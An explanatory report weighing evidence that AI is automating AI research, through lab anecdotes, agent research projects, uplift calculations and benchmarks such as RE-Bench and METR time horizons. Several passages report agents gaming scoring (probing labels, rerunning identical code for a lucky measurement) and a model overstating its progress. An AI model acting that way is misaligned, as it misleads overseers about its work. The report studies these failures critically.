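# Evidence that AI is automating AI research: anecdotes, benchmarks, lab surveys and controlled studies compared

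## What it means to say that AI is automating AI research

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI, such as choosing questions, writing code, running experiments and analysing results. Most of this now happens through agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. In 2023, the best models could complete AI research tasks that take an expert seconds. By September 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they were completing tasks that take an expert hours to days, and some staff at leading AI companies had handed over all of their coding to AI. Many forecasters follow this closely because AI systems that speed up AI research could help produce better AI systems, which could then speed up the research further.

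There is dispute over how much faster the research has become. A randomised trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed open-source programmers down by about 20%. A poll of staff at the AI company Anthropic in March 2026 gave a median gain of 4x, and in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, the evaluation nonprofit that ran the trial, cites all three figures in a single note. They measure different things, since the trial timed people on ordinary software tasks, the poll collected opinions about output, and the third figure counts only the amount of code merged.

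### The work inside a frontier lab

Measuring how much of a job AI does requires a list of the job's tasks. Economists usually take this list from O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that occupation is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware or software, which would cover nearly everything a programmer does.

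In June 2026, three researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, drew up a more detailed list. Their *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Each phase has its own inputs and outputs. For "run", the input can be a finished benchmark with its supporting infrastructure, and the output a set of results. This phase includes watching training runs and catching problems as they arise, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the models that customers use stable. The six phases contain more than sixty tasks in total. The researchers split a task in two wherever they thought AI would take over its parts at very different times. They made especially fine distinctions between tasks that depend on taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree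 about how soon AI will manage those.

They then rated each task from 0 to 5 according to how far current AI automates it.

| Level | Label | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI contributes nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for looking things up or polishing text; the work goes on as before |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person does most of the steering and checks everything |
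| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person takes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

For a sense of how such ratings come out, there is *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, whose core contributors rated their own work on a similar scale. They put experimentation and monitoring at level 4, along with deployment engineering. Designing the model's architecture and designing its learning algorithm came out at level 2, and neither got a single rating above 3. The remaining seven tasks sat at level 3. So in this team AI ran the experiments and people still did most of the inventing. (On the team's scale, level 5 requires AI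 to pick the research objectives as well.)

Anthropic has applied the 0–5 scale to its whole research operation. It estimated that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher, and that AI led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, cited in Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*).

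These levels describe a division of labour, not speed. A task can move from level 2 to level 4 and still take as long as before if the person supervising has to read everything the agent produced. A percentage of "the work" also depends on whether one counts tasks, hours or importance. Epoch's researchers call their own ratings quite subjective, and they raise the harder problem that some tasks on the list may never need automating. For example, people write memos to share findings, but AI systems might have other ways of doing that. If AI makes progress in ways unlike current human research, a list of human tasks would not capture any of it.

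### From what a model can do to how fast AI improves

Claims about automation often conflate five quantities. Capability is what a model can do when given a task. Use is how much work people give it. Time saved is how much sooner a particular task gets done. The value of a person's output is how much all of their work is worth to the project. The pace of AI progress is how fast models improve. An increase in any of the first four often raises the next, but it may not.

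Capability does not guarantee use, partly because tests are narrower than jobs. Epoch's researchers contrast fine-tuning a small, old model like GPT-2, which makes a good test question, with coordinating five projects at once, over a million lines of code, where nobody has defined success, which is closer to the job. Capability is also uneven. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, and a team that has seen such failures will keep some of its work from AI. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

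Heavy use of AI need not save time either. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio does not show whether the agents saved time, because it includes no comparison with what would have happened without AI. People also have to write the instructions, check the results and discard the bad ones. The programmers in the early-2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

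Saved time produces valuable output only if people spend it on something that matters. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard for her data because it now takes minutes, though the project hardly needs one.

The last link, from the value of each person's output to the pace of progress, is loose because research depends on computing power as well as labour. A researcher who can prepare twice as many experiments still has to wait for the same chips. Kwa applies a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which implies that researchers' output would have to rise about 3.5x to double the overall pace of research and development with the same compute. The pace of progress is also an unreliable guide to how much AI contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined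 tasks at roughly twice the earlier rate. But according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributed only about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other factors probably contributed more in late 2025.

### Speed, value and the choice of task list

Uplift is the gain from having AI compared with not having it. Speed uplift is how many times longer a given set of tasks would have taken without AI:

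speed uplift = hours the tasks take without AI ÷ hours they take with AI

Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total output is with AI than without it. The two measures can differ a great deal, and the first difficulty is the phrase "a given set of tasks".

Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day coding and four on other work, and AI makes her coding four times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. The coding she used to do now takes one hour, so the old day's tasks take five hours instead of eight, a speed uplift of 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6x. If she keeps spending four hours on each kind of work, the coding she now does in a day would have taken sixteen hours without AI, and all of the day's tasks would have taken twenty. Measured on these new tasks, the uplift is 20 ÷ 8, or 2.5x. METR uses the same 2.5x example in an analysis of its own staff's work with coding agents.

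Both calculations are correct. The smaller figure is how much faster she could do her old work with AI, and the larger is how much longer her current work would take by hand. The figures differ because her mix of work has changed. Measured in the hours it would take by hand, she used to complete equal amounts of coding and other work, and now completes four times as much coding as other work. This shift towards tasks that AI has made faster, including tasks nobody would otherwise have done, is called task substitution.

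*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) puts her value uplift, meaning how many times more her new day is worth than her old one, between the two speed figures. With AI, she could have kept the old mix of tasks and done 1.6 times as much of everything in eight hours. If she prefers another mix, it must be worth at least that much to her, so her value uplift is at least 1.6x. Without AI, she could have spent her eight hours on the new mix and completed 40% of it. She chose the old mix instead, so the old day must have been worth at least 40% of the new one, and her value uplift is at most 2.5x.

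Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the result for cases where value grows in proportion to work, so that doubling all the work doubles its value. The result restates an old theorem about the cost of living, that when prices fall, a household's gain lies between the estimate based on what it used to buy and the estimate based on what it buys now.

The exact value uplift depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. In METR's simple illustration, value is the square root of the product of the two kinds of output. The researcher's day is then worth √(4 × 4) = 4 before AI and √(16 × 4) = 8 with it, a value uplift of 2x. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, she would do better to cut her coding to 1.6 hours and spend the rest of the day on everything else, and her gain would be 1.6x on any of the measures.

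METR works through a doubling and a fivefold speed-up of half the job. Its square-root rule extends easily to other cases:

| AI speeds up half of the job by | Speed uplift, old tasks | Value uplift | Speed uplift, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33x | 1.41x | 1.5x |
| 4x | 1.6x | 2x | 2.5x |
| 5x | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 20x | 1.90x | 4.47x | 10.5x |

The choice of task list matters little when the gain is modest but a great deal when it is large. In this example, the old-task figure always stays below 2x, because half of the old day goes on work that AI doesn't speed up, while the new-task figure has no upper limit.

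The speed uplift overstates the gain in value even more if the new list contains tasks that nobody would have done before. Suppose the researcher gives one of her four coding hours to that dashboard, which would have taken forty hours by hand. Her new day now holds fifty-six hours of old-style work, and her speed uplift rises from 2.5x to 7x. Yet if the dashboard is worth about as much to her as the hour of ordinary coding it replaced, the value of her day has not changed. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that add little and that people do only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them started building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one at the first attempt, which cut months of effort to minutes. He had built almost none before, which suggests they were not worth much to him. With enough tasks like these, the new-task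 figure can exceed the gain in value by any factor.

AI changes which tasks people do, and this is common enough to matter. An internal Anthropic survey, which METR cites, found that staff would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude, the company's model. Some programmers in a later trial told METR (2026) that they now attempted different kinds of tasks that suited their AI agents.

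How finely the list divides tasks also matters. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found regular use of Claude in O\*NET tasks that make up around 11% of work by wages, put the time saved at 80% (a fivefold speed-up), and combined the two as 0.11 × ln 5. METR suspects that the estimate is too high, even though O\*NET describes jobs as they were before AI, which makes this look like an old-task figure and so, if anything, too low. Each O\*NET entry covers many smaller tasks, and people bring Claude the ones it does well. A translator may get a fivefold speed-up on the paragraphs she pastes into a chatbot and much less on the rest of her translating. The list is too coarse to show this substitution within an entry. A list of AI research tasks as fine as Epoch's reduces the problem, though it can still occur with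 sixty entries.

All of this assumes that people know how much AI helps them with each task and arrange their day to get the most value from it. METR acknowledges that they may not, because they go by the speed-up they perceive, which can be wrong, and may use agents now to learn a skill for later. Kwa adds that coding with AI is often more fun than coding used to be. A researcher who codes because it is fun, or because she overrates her agent, can end up with a value uplift below even the 1.6x.

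Survey answers suggest that AI increases the speed of work more than its value. When METR asked 349 technical workers about both in early 2026, the median speed uplift was 3x, while the median value uplift ranged from 1.4x to 2x depending on the wording. METR guesses that people who answer Anthropic's polls have their new tasks in mind, which would raise a figure like 4x. It thinks the tasks in its own trials probably fall somewhere between an old task list and a new one. The eightfold rise in code isn't based on a task list, and converting it into an uplift requires assumptions about how much of a researcher's job is coding and how much the extra code is worth.

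## Anecdotes and single demonstrations

Much of the best-known evidence that AI is automating AI research is researchers' stories about their own work. The rest comes from single projects in which a company gave AI agents a research problem and published the outcome. An accurate account of a success shows that AI can do that kind of task under those conditions. It can't show how often AI succeeds, because the failed attempts are missing. It also can't show how much time AI saves on average, because AI may save a lot of time on one task but only a little on many others, and lose time on some.

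*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of automation at the company, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting after another, found an obscure debugging flag that was causing the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. So by mid-2026 an agent could diagnose a live fault in a frontier lab's training system with very little guidance. But Anthropic also reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded in only 76% of sessions on problems this open-ended. A fair average of the time saved would have to include the time people lost in the other sessions, where Claude fell short or needed correcting.

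### What would have happened without AI

Every claim about saved time depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the AI, so it matters who made the estimate and whether anyone would have done the work at all. In the debugging case, someone would have had to fix the fault, so Claude's two hours did replace human work. But Anthropic does not explain where the figure of two to three days comes from, and with so many jobs down, several engineers might have joined the search.

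Another anecdote comes from an Anthropic employee who had written no code for about five months. This is evidence about who writes the code, but without a counterfactual it doesn't show whether the employee got more done in those months. The employee was also an enthusiast, having begun "leaning hard into Claudifying" about a year earlier.

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw Claude estimated that a human would have needed four years. That is believable, since four years is roughly 1,000 working days, or a little over a day per fix, and tracking down a bug in somebody else's code can easily take that long. Still, the estimate is a guess by the person running the project.

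A bigger difficulty is that Anthropic lists the fixes among work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise". Without Claude, no engineer would have spent four years on them and the errors would have remained. The company's gain is therefore fewer errors, and its value is the harm those errors were causing. Anthropic had long put off this kind of clean-up, so it presumably valued the result at less than four years of an engineer's time. This is task substitution, and adding the four years to a total of research labour saved would count labour that nobody was going to supply.

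### The weak-to-strong supervision project

In April 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious demonstration, in which agents ran a research project from first ideas to final results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

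The teacher was a small model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the student had four billion. In the main task, a model judges which of two chatbot replies is better. The student learns from the teacher's labels, some of which are wrong, and the aim is to make it perform as well as if it had learned from correct ones. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

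performance gap recovered = (student's score with the method − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score after training on correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 70% recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each had an isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings, a store of code and a server that scored their submissions. They proposed methods, wrote the code, trained models and decided what to try next. After five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, they had recovered 97% of the gap. The computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

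Some of their methods were quite simple. One, which recovered 68%, first trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about. It then trained on the full set at half the learning rate, so that the noisier labels would undo less of what the student had learned.

People helped make this possible by choosing the problem, the models and the data, removing patterns in the data that agents might exploit, designing the scoring and supplying working code for the older methods. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the two people had.

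The 97% and 23% scores are only loosely comparable. The two people spent a week tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and started with the people's code. Two researchers with the same freedom might have done better. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned their test data into validation data, meaning data used to pick the best of many attempts, and a score picked this way tends to overstate how well a method works. Agents exploited the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Agents also found that they could learn the correct label by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose.

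The methods' performance on other tasks is a better guide. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, and gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up this test poorly. Because they tried only one method, the result is weak evidence that the agents' ideas fail at that scale, but there is no evidence yet that they work there.

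The original report is worth reading because later accounts leave out details. In its summary, Anthropic describes the method it tried on Claude Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues report that this method had recovered 78% in the small-model tests, well below the best. By June, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote only that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". It no longer mentioned that the two people had been tuning older methods, and it called direction-setting "the only meaningful role a human played", which understates the work of building the test.

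Even so, unlike a story about a single bug, the project shows that by spring 2026 agents could carry out every step between a research question and a tested method, provided they had a quick, cheap and automatic score to aim at. Anthropic chose the problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", and most questions in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended) have no such score.

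### How anecdotes mislead

People share successes more readily than failures. If a hundred researchers give an agent a hard problem and it succeeds for five of them, those five are the most likely to post about it. Anthropic published some failures in April 2026 in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, to explain why it thought the model could not replace its researchers. In one session described there, the model wrote a long tutorial on optimising code for a different type of chip. The user caught four factual errors, twice asked for a fact-check, and still found mistakes. In another, the model finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. It recorded one such outlier as a new best, which the user could have reported as a success if they had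 not checked the logs.

The human share of a success is hard to see from outside, and sometimes from inside as well. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others it was no longer clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic had traced the full timeline. (Anthropic adds that it looked mainly at positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had thought to credit to the model.)

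Anecdotes and demonstrations usually rely on a guess about how people would have done the same work without AI. One Anthropic employee got a set of results from Claude in a day or two with little help, and would have been "mildly impressed" if a junior colleague had produced the same in that time. Nobody actually gave the task to a junior colleague. Such guesses can even get the direction of the effect wrong, as when programmers in METR's early-2025 trial felt faster with AI although they were slower. Outside testers of Mythos Preview based their comparison partly on measurement. They gave the model an unpublished machine-learning task, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights behind the solution. The testers had timed people on a simplified version, and from that they estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to find, test and implement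 the four.

The person telling the story may also have a stake in it. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that OpenAI executives had to delete posts falsely claiming that GPT-5, the company's model at the time, had solved previously unsolved math problems. A stake in a claim is a reason to check who did the measuring, though it doesn't make the claim false. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements itself.

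A company can also have an interest in understating what its AI contributed. Anthropic played down the early claims about Mythos Preview's contributions while arguing that the model had not crossed a safety threshold for automated AI research. That gave it a reason to find the contributions smaller than they first looked, just as it has a commercial reason to publicise the 800 fixes.

### Researchers who no longer follow their own work

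Some testimony from the same companies is less flattering to AI. In *When AI builds itself*, one Anthropic employee describes days when everything works and nothing they do seems to matter, and other days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects similar statements from OpenAI researchers. Daniel Selsam wrote that his colleagues were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and that he barely looked at raw code any more. Another researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to have a second copy of Astra, the company's model, read what the first had produced. By roon's recollection, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations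 earlier.

These accounts affect how far one can trust the success stories. A person who hasn't read the code relies mainly on the agent's own report of what it did, which can be unreliable. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt writes that in his experience AI systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. In the tutorial session at Anthropic, for example, Mythos Preview reported that a training run had completed 100% of its planned length. After the user expressed doubt, the model found that it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. A user who trusted the report would have described the run as finished.

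The unflattering stories have the same weaknesses as the others. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors test whether lab staff understand their own work, so they were looking for statements of this kind. Three or four quotations can't show how common the loss of understanding is, though Bodkin and colleagues also observe more broadly that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. Staff who understand less of their work could also still be working faster, at least until something breaks that nobody understands.

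### What anecdotes are good for, and how to strengthen them

Despite these faults, anecdotes are useful, partly because they are available sooner. Someone can describe a new way of working on the day it starts, whereas a survey or a trial takes months to prepare and covers only what its designers already had in mind. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a widely read blog, quotes the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos on how he now explores a new idea. He used to build something clumsy himself or ask a student to run a quick test. Now he gives the question to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a few days of chip time, and gets a first answer with almost no human effort. The main change here may be in which questions he bothers to ask, and timing a fixed set of tasks would miss it. Another Anthropic employee regrets that people now ask Claude for the small favours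 they used to ask of colleagues, which helped hold a team together, and timing tasks would miss that too.

Anecdotes and single demonstrations also reveal failures. Anthropic learned from an internal report that Claude had re-run identical code about 160 times to get a lucky reading, a behaviour no benchmark was designed to detect. The agents in the weak-to-strong project recorded every dead end by default. Wen and colleagues point out that human researchers seldom publish theirs, so a full log can correct the bias towards successes as well as reveal new tricks.

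A later project was a much stronger demonstration. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and making up facts. The agents never saw the test questions, and for each behaviour the researchers kept one benchmark completely hidden from them. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system then froze the paper so that nobody could change the rationale to fit the result. Another model scanned the logs for cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. Two-thirds of those were repeat runs in the hope of a better score, and the researchers reported none of the 39 as a success.

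The top method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. Ten successes out of ten are stronger evidence of reliability than one success, although the researchers could only choose behaviours that somebody already knew how to measure.

They also recruited a larger human comparison group of 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans 20%. Chen and colleagues admit that this comparison is lopsided too. The researchers submitted written ideas and could not revise them after seeing the results,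 while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model's general abilities. That probably reflects the limits of first drafts in machine learning as much as the researchers' ability.

Chen and colleagues then tried again on a model of the size that Anthropic sells, where the April project had failed. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and brought it to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is a much better result than April's half-point difference, which was within the noise, though the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

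Outsiders have not replicated either project. Both came out of the same Anthropic fellowship programme, and two researchers worked on both. The code and data for the April project are public, so other groups can repeat it. Outside groups can also identify a model's weaknesses, as the testers of Mythos Preview did. They reported that it found four of the five insights but judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. They said these faults and a shortage of time had kept it from finding the fifth.

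A reader who meets a new report of this kind can ask:

- How many times did people try this, and what happened the other times?
- What did people supply? The problem, the method, the data and the scoring all count, and so does picking one good result out of many bad ones.
- Who estimated how long the work would have taken without AI, and did they have any comparable work to go on?
- Would anyone have done it without AI? If not, what is the result itself worth?
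- Who checked the result, and did they look at the work or only at the agent's summary of it?
- Did the method hold up on data and models that played no part in developing it?
- What does the speaker gain if people believe the story, and has anyone without that interest seen the logs or repeated the work?

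## How benchmarks of AI research ability are built and scored

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule, both fixed before anyone runs the model. Every attempt counts, so the results include the failures that anecdotes leave out. Other people can run the same tasks on the next model and compare the results. However, somebody has to turn research into tasks that can be marked hundreds of times with little effort. This is easiest for code, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering, with much less on coming up with research ideas or choosing between them.

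### RE-Bench, piece by piece

METR released *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues) in November 2024. The models it first tested are long out of date, but the benchmark has all the usual parts and an unusually careful comparison with people. It contains seven research-engineering problems. In one, the agent gets a script that trains a language model further on new data, and must make the script run faster without changing what it does. In another, METR has scrambled the part of a small language model that turns words into numbers, and the agent must recover as much of the model's performance as it can.

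Each problem comes with a scoring function, a time budget, some powerful chips and a starting solution that works but leaves a lot of room for improvement. METR also wrote a strong reference solution for each problem and hid it from the agents.

The raw scores are in different units, such as running time for one problem and prediction error for another. To average them, METR puts each on a common scale:

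normalised score = (agent's score − starting solution's score) ÷ (reference solution's score − starting solution's score)

An agent that makes no improvement scores 0, and one that matches the reference solution scores 1. Anthropic's weak-to-strong project calculated the share of the gap its agents recovered in the same way. For speed problems, the raw score is the logarithm of the running time, so each halving counts equally. If the starting script takes eight minutes and the reference script takes two, the reference has halved the time twice. An agent that reaches four minutes has halved it once and scores 0.5, while one that reaches one minute has halved it three times and scores 1.5.

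To provide a human comparison, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. About 82% of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. The problems were therefore hard but possible in a working day, which is about the right difficulty for a comparison.

Whether the agents or the experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With a total of 32 hours split across several attempts, and only the best attempt counted, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

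The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. In two hours they had tried many quick improvements, while an expert might still have been reading the code, so the agents' fourfold lead was partly due to the experts having barely begun. After that, the agents of 2024 gained little from continuing the same attempt. They did better by starting again many times and keeping the best result, while the experts kept building on what they had learned. Even so, one agent wrote low-level chip code that ran faster than any expert's. Whether AI beat the experts at research engineering therefore depended on the time limit.

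OpenAI saw the same pattern a few months later on PaperBench (described below). Its o1 model led a group of machine-learning PhDs for the first hours, but they overtook it after about a day.

METR later added RE-Bench to a larger collection of tasks and has since moved to harder ones. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September 2026, METR had ten business days of access to the model and tested it on five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Like a RE-Bench problem, it provides working code to improve and a number to lower, in this case training time. Another task used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated, so it came closer to testing judgment.

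METR has also begun to set tasks that only people can grade. In one, models design a new evaluation and METR's researchers grade it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of these evaluations useful, though the grades had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Opus 5.5. Most benchmarks avoid this kind of grading because it is slow and depends on the grader's taste.

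### SWE-bench, MLE-bench, PaperBench and CORE-Bench

Four other benchmarks come up constantly in arguments about automated research. Only two of them, MLE-bench and PaperBench, consist entirely of machine-learning work.

SWE-bench (2023) tests ordinary software work. The model gets an open-source codebase and a real bug report, and has to write a fix. The fix is scored automatically by checking that tests that used to fail now pass and tests that used to pass still do.

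MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, reuses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent trains a model and submits predictions, and the benchmark compares its score with the human entrants' scores to determine whether it would have won a medal.

PaperBench (OpenAI, 2025) is harder to score. The agent gets one of 20 recent machine-learning papers and must reproduce its results without the authors' code. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to break the 20 tasks into a total of 8,316 small requirements, and another AI model judges whether the agent has met each one.

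CORE-Bench (2024), built by researchers at Princeton, is easier because the agent starts with the code and data. It has to get the code running and then answer questions about the results. The tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2% of bugs fixed (2023) | Saturated; Claude Mythos Preview scored about 94% on a checked subset in April 2026 |
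| MLE-bench | A medal in 17% of competitions (2024) | Launch score only |
| PaperBench | 21% of the marks (2025) | Launch score only |
| CORE-Bench | About 20% on the hardest level (2024) | Saturated within fifteen months |

The launch scores for MLE-bench and PaperBench come from 2024 models, so they are useful as a baseline for measuring progress but don't show what current models can do.

A benchmark is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Anthropic considers both SWE-bench and CORE-Bench saturated. It also notes that benchmarks often saturate below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or impossible and some official answers are wrong. A model that scores 94% may have solved every solvable problem, and a rise to 96% might only mean that it guessed what a faulty test would accept.

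### The time horizon

A percentage score is hard to interpret because it depends on how hard the tasks are. METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025, instead measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the three stages of the measurement. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8).

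METR then has an agent attempt each task six times. Last, it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s × (log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, or the length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and s is the slope, or how quickly the odds of success fall each time the length doubles. Because the curve uses the logarithm of length, going from one hour to two lowers the odds by the same factor as going from eight to sixteen.

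A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of about 6 hours (16 ÷ 2^1.39). An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so with a slope of 1 the task has to be 1.39 doublings shorter than 16 hours.

Real curves can be flatter. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of only about 30 minutes. Those two points imply a slope of roughly 0.57. A flatter slope makes a large difference at the short end, as these figures for two imaginary models with the same 16-hour horizon show:

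| Length of task | Success with a slope of 1 | Success with a slope of 0.57 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 91% |
| 4 hours | 88% | 76% |
| 8 hours | 73% | 64% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 27% | 36% |
| 80% horizon | 6 hours | 3 hours |

A lab that wants to hand over work without checking it would care much more about the top rows than the 16-hour headline figure. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones would ruin the estimate.

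The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on METR's first task set. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

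### METR's estimates and the limit of its tasks

METR expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 at the start of 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models. The first three rows below come from that release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and those for Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites The Decoder. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, which reflects uncertainty from the particular tasks and runs used.

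| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

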